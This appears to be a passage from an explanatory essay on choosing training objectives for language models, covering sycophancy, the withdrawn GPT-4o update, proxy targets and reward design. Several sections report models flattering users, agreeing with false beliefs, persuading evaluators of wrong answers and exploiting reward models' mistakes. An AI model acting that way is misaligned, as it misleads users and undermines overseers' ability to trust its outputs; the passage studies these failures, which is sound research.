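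The tendency to give in to an objection developed differently, starting to increase with supervised fine-tuning. After a model answered correctly, the researchers replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The base models mostly kept their answers, but every later version dropped correct answers more often than its base model. Among the Tülu 3 models, the version with only supervised fine-tuning gave in most, and preference training reduced the problem. In the OLMo-2 models, the problem grew at every stage. The main tests used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and examined only which answer letter the model chose, so the pattern may differ in larger models or in those that reason before answering.

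These results count against the strongest criticism of learning from preferences. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that sycophancy is built into the method, because agreement looks like quality and no amount of preference data can separate the two. More data from the same raters would reproduce the same bias, much as more raters can't change the 60–40 result. But the reward models scored correction above agreement on most of the prompts Shapira and colleagues tried, and preference training made the Tülu models less likely to give in. The size of the problem seems to depend heavily on who rates the answers and which ones they compare.

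### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each of the update's changes had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment that removed one change at a time.

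The update also did well on standard evaluations, and the users who tried it in a small comparison with the existing model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because of the good quantitative results. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

The trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. If thumbs-up ratings favour flattery, users in a short trial will probably favour it too. The experts noticed something because they judged the model by a different standard. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (Willison, 2025) quotes an earlier OpenAI statement that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Someone who gets enthusiastic support for quitting a job may press thumbs-up at once and regret the advice a month later,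 but the rating does not record that regret.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that sycophancy should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since that person is most likely to share any mistake in the prompt. Thumbs-up data are collected this way. The suggestion fits the GPT-4o episode, but they have not tested it. User feedback also helped afterwards, as one of the signals that alerted OpenAI within two days that something was wrong.

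### Persuasive answers and correct ones

The GPT-4o case concerned tone and advice, where the right answer can be hard to determine. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues studied programming problems and questions about texts, all with known correct answers. Training on an imperfect reward based on human judgment led models to persuade evaluators even when their answers were wrong.

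They then tried a reward based only on correctness. A response to a question earned it if the answer was correct, and a program earned it if it passed every test. Correctness improved, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. On the questions, the reward did nothing to improve the explanations, so these were often unconvincing, and evaluators tended to say they were unsure.

People can therefore approve of a wrong answer or reject a correct one. An evaluation based on human approval, as InstructGPT's main one was, might rank a persuasive model above a more accurate one. The risk is greatest when checking an answer takes much longer than reading it. For example, a reader can easily see whether a poem rhymes, but few people will trace every step of a long program.

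### Rules, raters and combined signals

One response is to write down what good behaviour is and have a model grade answers against the text, as in constitutional AI, which Anthropic proposed in 2022. Shapira and colleagues think their results support such methods, because explicit rules need not inherit the raters' preference for agreement. But a rule has no effect unless developers apply it through a reward or a test. For example, OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the GPT-4o update.

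Developers can also improve the ratings, for example by having someone other than a prompt's author judge the answers. Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking raters to describe or correct a summary's faults, since raters might agree on those more easily than on which of several flawed summaries is best. When they asked people to pick the best of four summaries of a Reddit post, two hired raters agreed 46 percent of the time and two of the researchers agreed 61 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent expected by chance. The researchers probably agreed more often partly because of their care and expertise, but even they disagreed more than a third of the time. Better raters make fewer mistakes, but using them doesn't settle whose preferences should count when people want different things.

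A third option is to add another signal to the reward. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty for agreeing with false beliefs that would stop fine-tuning from making sycophancy worse. In the example above, agreement earned exactly 1 more, so subtracting 1 would keep the rate of agreement at 20 percent. In earlier experiments by other researchers, such penalties reduced sycophancy. But it is hard to build a program that reliably detects agreement with a false belief, including when it is only implied, and the model would also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

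Combining signals can hide conflicts between them. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on an Anthropic data set in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They then tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

| Reward model | Scored the harmful answer higher | Accuracy at judging helpfulness |
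|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness ratings only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, combined in one score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with a cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model trained only on harmlessness was safe but no better than chance at recognizing a helpful answer. The cautious version in the last row learns a range of scores for each answer and uses a value near the bottom of that range, so an answer that some raters would love and others would reject gets a low score. This version nearly halved the failures of the ordinary combined model but was slightly less accurate. Scoring answers this way would be a poor choice for the college chatbot, because information about the Pell Grant also divides its users.

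OpenAI responded to its mistake mainly by changing how it approves new models. It promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception, as reasons to block a release based on testers' impressions, even when trials with users look good. The testers' impressions were valuable in April 2025 because they differed from the signals used in training. If developers also used those impressions as a reward, they would need another way to check the result.

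## Choosing an objective when nobody knows which will work

A car insurer can use records of past drivers to estimate how many of its customers will crash next year, though not which ones. It can therefore compare two policies by their expected cost. Economists since Frank Knight in 1921 call this kind of situation risk, and distinguish it from situations in which nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probabilities.

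Deep uncertainty means that decision makers cannot list the possible outcomes or cannot agree on their probabilities. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* extends the definition to disagreement about how to value the outcomes and about which model describes the forces at work. The Channel Tunnel's planners forecast far more rail passengers than ever came, partly because most of their studies left out low-cost airlines. More precise figures for ferry traffic would not have corrected this omission.

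The choice of an objective for a large language model often fits this description. Nobody can predict from theory which abilities a lower loss will bring. Few developers have tried an unfamiliar objective at the largest scale, so nobody knows how often one succeeds. Users also want different things from the same model. In 2018, researchers compared BERT with GPT-1 on tests that did not include following written instructions, the use that later mattered most.

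Training takes so much computing time that researchers can't easily learn by trial and error. *GAPERON* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes how a French public research team trained three language models on national supercomputers. The largest run took 211,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). The team had access to one of the machines for three months and could not have restarted a failed run.

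Many other choices of objective involve only ordinary risk. An engineer can train a spam filter with each of two losses overnight and see which filter annoys users less. The courier can quote 12 minutes one month and 20 the next, and compare the results.

### How a car-loan project settled on a credit score

Teams seldom choose an objective by listing the candidates and comparing them. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, followed a project at a company they call CarCorp while one of them worked for six months with its parent company's data scientists. CarCorp collects the details of people with poor credit who want a car loan and sells those details to dealers as leads. Its managers wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

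The business staff had different ideas of what made a lead good, but agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business. They settled on judging a lead by whether the dealer could arrange a loan for the person. Dealers have different rules, so the first version of the task was to match each person with the dealer most likely to approve the loan. CarCorp had processed almost two million leads in 2017 alone, but few dealers told it which ones they had approved, so the data scientists said they could not train a model to do this.

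The team then turned to credit scores, which it had for about a tenth of the leads. The scores came as ranges that overlapped between suppliers. For example, one supplier might report 476–525 and another 451–500. Business analysts said that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chance of a loan, according to market research and trade wisdom, so the team set out to predict who scored above 500.

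This last version failed. People in the 476–525 range could be on either side of the line, and the models separated them only slightly better than a coin flip. The team considered buying data from the credit bureau Experian but could not tell whether it would help without buying it first. Two months later the company halted the project.

The two versions of the task would have treated borrowers differently. Matching would have given most people some chance of reaching a dealer, but it would have repeated the dealers' past preferences, including any prejudices. The cutoff would have hidden everyone below 500 from every dealer, although it might have introduced dealers to customers they had overlooked. Passi and Barocas do not think either version is obviously fairer, and the team never debated the question. An analyst later blamed the failure on the difficulty of distinguishing kinds of bad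 credit, a problem that arose from the final version of the task, not from the original goal.

This is one project, though the researchers saw similar changes in others at the company. It suggests that premise 4, which is about someone who has to judge an objective without a guarantee, understates the difficulty. At CarCorp, nobody judged the final objective as a whole. It resulted from a series of substitutions, each of which made sense given the data available.

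### Firm about accuracy, flexible about meaning

Interviews with 15 data scientists in education and health care suggest that such substitutions are common. *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) describes one who wanted to predict complications of diabetes and started with heart disease. Heart disease was hard to predict, so the data scientist switched to kidney function, which was closely related to measurements the model already used as inputs. The switch made the task easier but left it unclear whether the model predicted anything new. The data scientist accepted this because the project was a demonstration, but would have been stricter in a clinic.

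Several interviewees had firm cutoffs for accuracy. One went ahead with a project only if the model had at least a 70 percent chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one. The interviewees were more flexible about whether the target measured the right thing, probably because no single number measures that. Accuracy cutoffs favour targets that are easy to predict, whether or not they serve the project's purpose.

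Copying an established choice is also risky. The designer of an essay-scoring tool adopted the field's most prominent measure of accuracy, and the resulting model almost never gave the top mark of six. Some students rewrote their essays 30 to 60 times trying to get a six.

One of the 15 did abandon an accurate model. It predicted the results of tests for coeliac disease, but doctors had ordered those tests only for patients who already seemed ill, and the clinic wanted to screen everyone. The problem didn't show up in the accuracy figure, and the data scientist found it by asking how the patients got into the data.

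### Training tasks modelled on tests

Developers of language models face a similar choice when they select tasks for reinforcement learning. Sutskever, who had left OpenAI and was running Safe Superintelligence, discussed this choice with Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* in November 2025. He said pretraining had spared people the decision because the answer was to use all the data. In reinforcement learning, someone has to design or select every task, and Sutskever had heard that all the companies have teams that do this. He thought these teams inadvertently "take inspiration from the evals", the tests by which people will judge the model, because everyone wants good scores on release day.

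Sutskever compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best with another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thought the models of the time resembled the first. This might explain why those models did so well on hard tests but, when asked to fix a bug, could introduce a second one and then bring back the first.

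His account is partly hearsay and partly conjecture, and companies publish little about how they choose tasks. If he is right, a benchmark score is closer to a training score than to a test score, because the guarantee for held-out data assumes that the test did not influence what the designer trained.

Filtering web text for quality may also unintentionally increase the share of benchmark questions in pretraining data. Godey and colleagues found that automatic quality filters tend to give leaked benchmark questions very high scores.

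### The pull of checkable answers

Checkable tasks are attractive because they replace a fallible judge with a rule. The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero, rewarding it for a correct final answer or a program that passed its tests, and separately for putting its reasoning between the required markers. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent during training. DeepSeek decided against a learned reward model because it found that the model being trained could learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes over long training, and because retraining the reward model would take more computing power.

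These rewards left out much of what people want from an answer. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. For R1, DeepSeek added examples of readable reasoning and a reward for keeping to one language, though that reward slightly reduced accuracy. In a later stage, it used reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. Although programs can check software engineering tasks, DeepSeek made little use of these tasks because the checks took too long. R1 was not much better at them than the model it was built from.

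A reward for the final answer also doesn't measure the quality of the steps that led to it. If a model reaches the right answer after a long detour, training strengthens the detour too. Sutskever's remedy is a value function, which estimates partway through how well the work is going. A chess player who has just lost a piece can likewise tell that something went wrong before the game ends. Patel objected that, according to DeepSeek's paper, such estimates may be hard to learn for long chains of reasoning. Sutskever expected researchers to overcome this, but said that a value function would only make training faster, so researchers still wouldn't know whether they had set the right task.

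High scores after such training can mislead designers about the reward. For example, rewarding answers at random gave one Qwen model most of the improvement that rewarding correct answers did.

### Defining the problem

Shunyu Yao, who helped develop several well-known AI agents and a standard test of agents' programming ability, argues in *The Second Half* (2025) that a single reinforcement learning recipe now works on tasks as different as software engineering, creative writing and competition mathematics. Yao concludes that the field will turn "from solving problems to defining problems" and that evaluation will matter more than training, so researchers should change their priorities.

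Yao was struck that AI had beaten world champions and passed professional exams without much effect on the economy, and blamed the way people test it. In a typical test, the AI gets a task and has to answer it without the chance to ask questions along the way that a person at work would have. People also test AI on each problem separately, whereas an engineer who fixes one fault after another in a program gets better at working on it.

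Yao wrote that reinforcement learning finally generalizes, while Sutskever said seven months later that models generalize dramatically worse than people. They may mean different things by "generalize". The same training method can work on many tasks even if what a model learns on one task transfers poorly to the next. In that case developers have to define each task they care about, which makes Yao's advice more important but also much more work to follow. Sutskever's observation also suggests that if developers copy good tests into training, each improved test will soon need a replacement.

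### What a small pilot can show

An obvious way to reduce the risk is to try an objective on a small model first. Godey and colleagues had a promising alternative to ordinary next-token prediction, called contrastive weight tying. In next-token prediction, their models gave a probability to each of 128,256 possible tokens. With contrastive weight tying, the network skips these probabilities and produces a list of numbers, which training makes more similar to the list representing the correct token than to the lists representing other tokens. In earlier work, a model with 70 million parameters had done better with this objective than with next-token prediction for a similar amount of computation.

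They tried the alternative objective on much larger models, with the same data and hardware as their main runs. A training step took 2.60 seconds instead of 3.18 at 1.5 billion parameters, and 1.88 instead of 2.24 at 8 billion. Early in training, for the same number of GPU-hours, the alternative matched or slightly beat next-token prediction on benchmarks. Then its scores stopped rising while the ordinary models' continued to improve, and the team kept next-token prediction.

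| Model size | Trial of the alternative | Main run with next-token prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 75,000 GPU-hours, 1.4 trillion tokens | 168,000 GPU-hours, 3 trillion tokens |
| 8 billion | 17,000 GPU-hours, 0.5 trillion tokens | 164,000 GPU-hours, 4 trillion tokens |

The trial at the smaller size used almost half as much computing time as the main run. Stopping it during the early lead would have saved computing time but led to choosing the wrong objective. The trials do not show why the scores stalled, and different settings might have prevented the stall.

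For example, suppose a model's score after t trillion tokens is 60 − 20/t with objective A and 70 − 35/t with objective B. After one trillion tokens, A leads by 40 to 35. The scores are level at 1.5 trillion, and after three trillion B leads by about 58 to 53. At one trillion tokens, B's score is rising almost twice as fast as A's, so a team should compare the slopes as well as the scores. Real curves are noisy, though, and nobody knows their formulas in advance.

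Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, found a similar reversal in a different kind of system, which translates a language model's internal activity into a short list of concepts. They trained it to predict the text that follows and compared it with a standard method that reconstructs the activity. With fewer than 36 million training tokens, their objective gave concepts that were easier to interpret. With more, interpretability levelled off and the best version of the standard method overtook it. They expected better results from matching the language model's own predictions instead of the actual text, but that version seemed to level off even sooner.

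A pilot experiment can also fail even when the idea is good. A small model may lack an ability that appears only at a larger scale, or the code may contain a bug. Sutskever told Patel that researchers therefore need a "top-down belief", a conviction about how things must work, to keep them going when experiments contradict it. He bases his own convictions on beauty, simplicity and inspiration from the brain.

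Probability theory supports some persistence after a failed trial. Suppose a researcher thinks an idea has an 80 percent chance of being right, that bugs make good ideas fail in 40 percent of trials, and that bad ideas always fail. After one failure, the idea still has a 62 percent chance of being right. After a second, independent failure, the chance is 39 percent. These results depend heavily on the initial 80 percent, and the idea's apparent beauty justifies that figure only if ideas that seemed equally beautiful have usually worked.

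### Several requirements, and a procedure for finding them

A designer can also use more than one measure. Human drivers often roll through stop signs, so a car trained only to imitate them will probably do the same. A separate requirement to stop fully would catch the fault. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give guarantees for designers who hold some requirements back from training, but the guarantees cover only requirements similar to those someone thought to include.

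*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) offers people who are not experts in reinforcement learning a procedure for finding what to include in a reward function. The designer lists some aims, then asks why each one matters until the answers stop leading to anything more basic. For a car journey, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both turn out to be ways of saving time. The designer then picks something measurable for each basic aim, such as the length of the trip in seconds.

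The second step removes duplicates. The designer draws a diagram of which measurements cause which others. A measurement is covered if the designer includes it in the reward, or if it has causes in the diagram and all of them are covered. If traffic and distance together determine the length of a trip, a designer who includes both in the reward can leave out the length. Shi and Knox prove that a standard algorithm finds the least burdensome set of measurements that covers everything the designer wants to account for.

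In the third step, the designer finds the weights by choosing between hypothetical outcomes. Suppose a minute of someone's time is worth between nothing and one dollar. If they would pay five dollars to save ten minutes, a minute is worth at least 50 cents to them, which rules out the lower half of the range. Seven such answers narrow the value to within a cent. The number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of terms in the reward.

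The procedure forces designers to say why they want each thing, which nobody at CarCorp had to do. But the rest of the method rests on two strong assumptions: that the diagram of causes is correct and that the reward is a weighted sum. With a weighted sum, each extra minute lowers the reward by the same amount, even the one that makes the passenger miss a flight, unless the designer builds in an exception. A single mistaken answer can also permanently rule out the true weights. Shi and Knox provide proofs but no experiments.

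Their own example shows how easily a designer can choose a poor proxy. To reduce collisions, they suggest measuring peak acceleration or jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes), but a car that brakes hard to avoid a child would score badly on both. To keep a system from gaming a measure, they suggest using several, so that the system can satisfy all of them only by doing roughly what the designer wants. This works if the measures have different weaknesses, and the designer again has to judge whether they do.

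### Choices that are cheap to reverse

Someone who cannot assign probabilities to possible futures can still consider the regret of each choice, which is how far it falls short of the best choice for a given future. Suppose a team in 2018 had rated two objectives from 0 to 10 in each of two possible futures.

| Choice | If people mostly classify text | If people mostly want text written | Largest regret |
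|---|---|---|---|
| Masked prediction | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| Next-token prediction | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| Either, with a later switch costing 1 point | at least 8 | at least 8 | 1 |

Choosing the smallest regret favours next-token prediction and requires no estimate of which future is likelier. The first choice hardly matters if switching later is easy. This was roughly true of the two objectives in the table, since converting a finished model took less computation than training a new one. But the ratings are invented, and the method covers only the futures on the list. A team in 2018 that had not thought of the second column would have chosen masked prediction and expected no regret.

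Developers can also keep their options open during training. Godey and colleagues saved hundreds of intermediate versions of their models and held the learning rate steady for long periods, which made it easier to resume training from any saved version. They used this flexibility to change the data mixture several times during a run.

Reversing a choice doesn't always undo its effects. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update to GPT-4o within days, but this did nothing for anyone who had already acted on the model's advice.

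### Tests that the designers did not choose

People who choose an objective tend to choose tests that share its assumptions. Godey and colleagues selected web pages for the quality of the writing, while many other developers select for educational value. When a language model judged samples of text, their early models did better than similar ones in both French and English, but they did worse than most on standard benchmarks. Which choice of data looks right therefore depends on which test developers prioritize.

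The team also trained a version on the benchmarks' test questions. Its scores became competitive, even on some benchmarks it had not trained on, but its writing got moderately worse. Someone who saw only the scores would have preferred this version.

An independent measurement can be useful even when it covers only a few cases. Guerdan and colleagues interviewed a data scientist who wanted to know whether changes to a mathematics platform helped weak readers. Few schools could supply reading scores, so the data scientist estimated reading ability from students' work in an early lesson and checked the estimates against the available scores. The schools that share scores may differ from the rest, but the check could have shown that the estimates were useless, which more platform data could not have done.

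An outside test helps most when the testers start from the system's purpose and choose their own measure of it. Otherwise they can repeat the developers' choice of proxy. The Society of Actuaries had no part in designing the health-care algorithm that predicted cost, but it also used cost as the proxy in its test. Testers also need to keep the test private, or developers may use it in training.

### Searching without an objective

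In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman doubt that an ambitious objective is much of a guide, because the steps that lead to it often look nothing like it. The inventors of the vacuum tube were not trying to build a computer, and someone who judged every nineteenth-century invention by how well it computed would have thrown away the ideas that led to computers.

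Their main experiment used a simulated robot in a maze. An evolutionary search made slightly altered copies of the neural networks that scored best, generation after generation. One version of the search scored a network by how close to the exit its robot finished. The other version, called novelty search, ignored the exit and scored a network by

> the average distance from its robot's final position to the nearest final positions that other robots had reached.

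The harder maze had dead ends close to the exit. A robot in one of them scored well for closeness, and any step toward the real route lowered its score. Rewarding closeness solved this maze in 3 of 40 runs, and novelty search solved it in 39. Once robots had filled the dead ends, reaching them no longer counted as novel, so the search spread along the corridors until a robot reached the exit.

One objection is that the closeness score was a bad proxy, because distance measured along the corridors would have led the robot straight out. Stanley and Lehman can answer that anyone able to calculate that distance already knows the way, and that researchers don't know the way to a discovery in advance.

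A more serious objection is that novelty search also relies on a designer's choice. Lehman and Stanley counted a robot's behavior as new if it finished somewhere new, which makes sense in a maze. If they had counted new patterns of wheel movement instead, a robot could have kept producing new behavior by spinning in different ways at the start. Novelty search usually failed too when they opened the outer wall, which let robots find endless new places outside. A language model can produce far more kinds of nonsense than a maze has positions, so someone would still have to decide which differences count.

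Stanley and Lehman accept that objectives work well for modest goals. Their argument applies mainly to how a whole field should spread its efforts, and it supports letting different groups pursue different objectives, including some that currently score worse. It is less useful to a team with one large training run, because the run has to minimize some objective.

The history of next-token prediction partly fits their account. The GPT-1 team used it to improve scores on tasks such as classification, and it led to chatbots they had not set out to build. But OpenAI got from GPT-2 to GPT-3 largely by pursuing the same objective with a bigger model and more data, the kind of direct search that failed in the maze.
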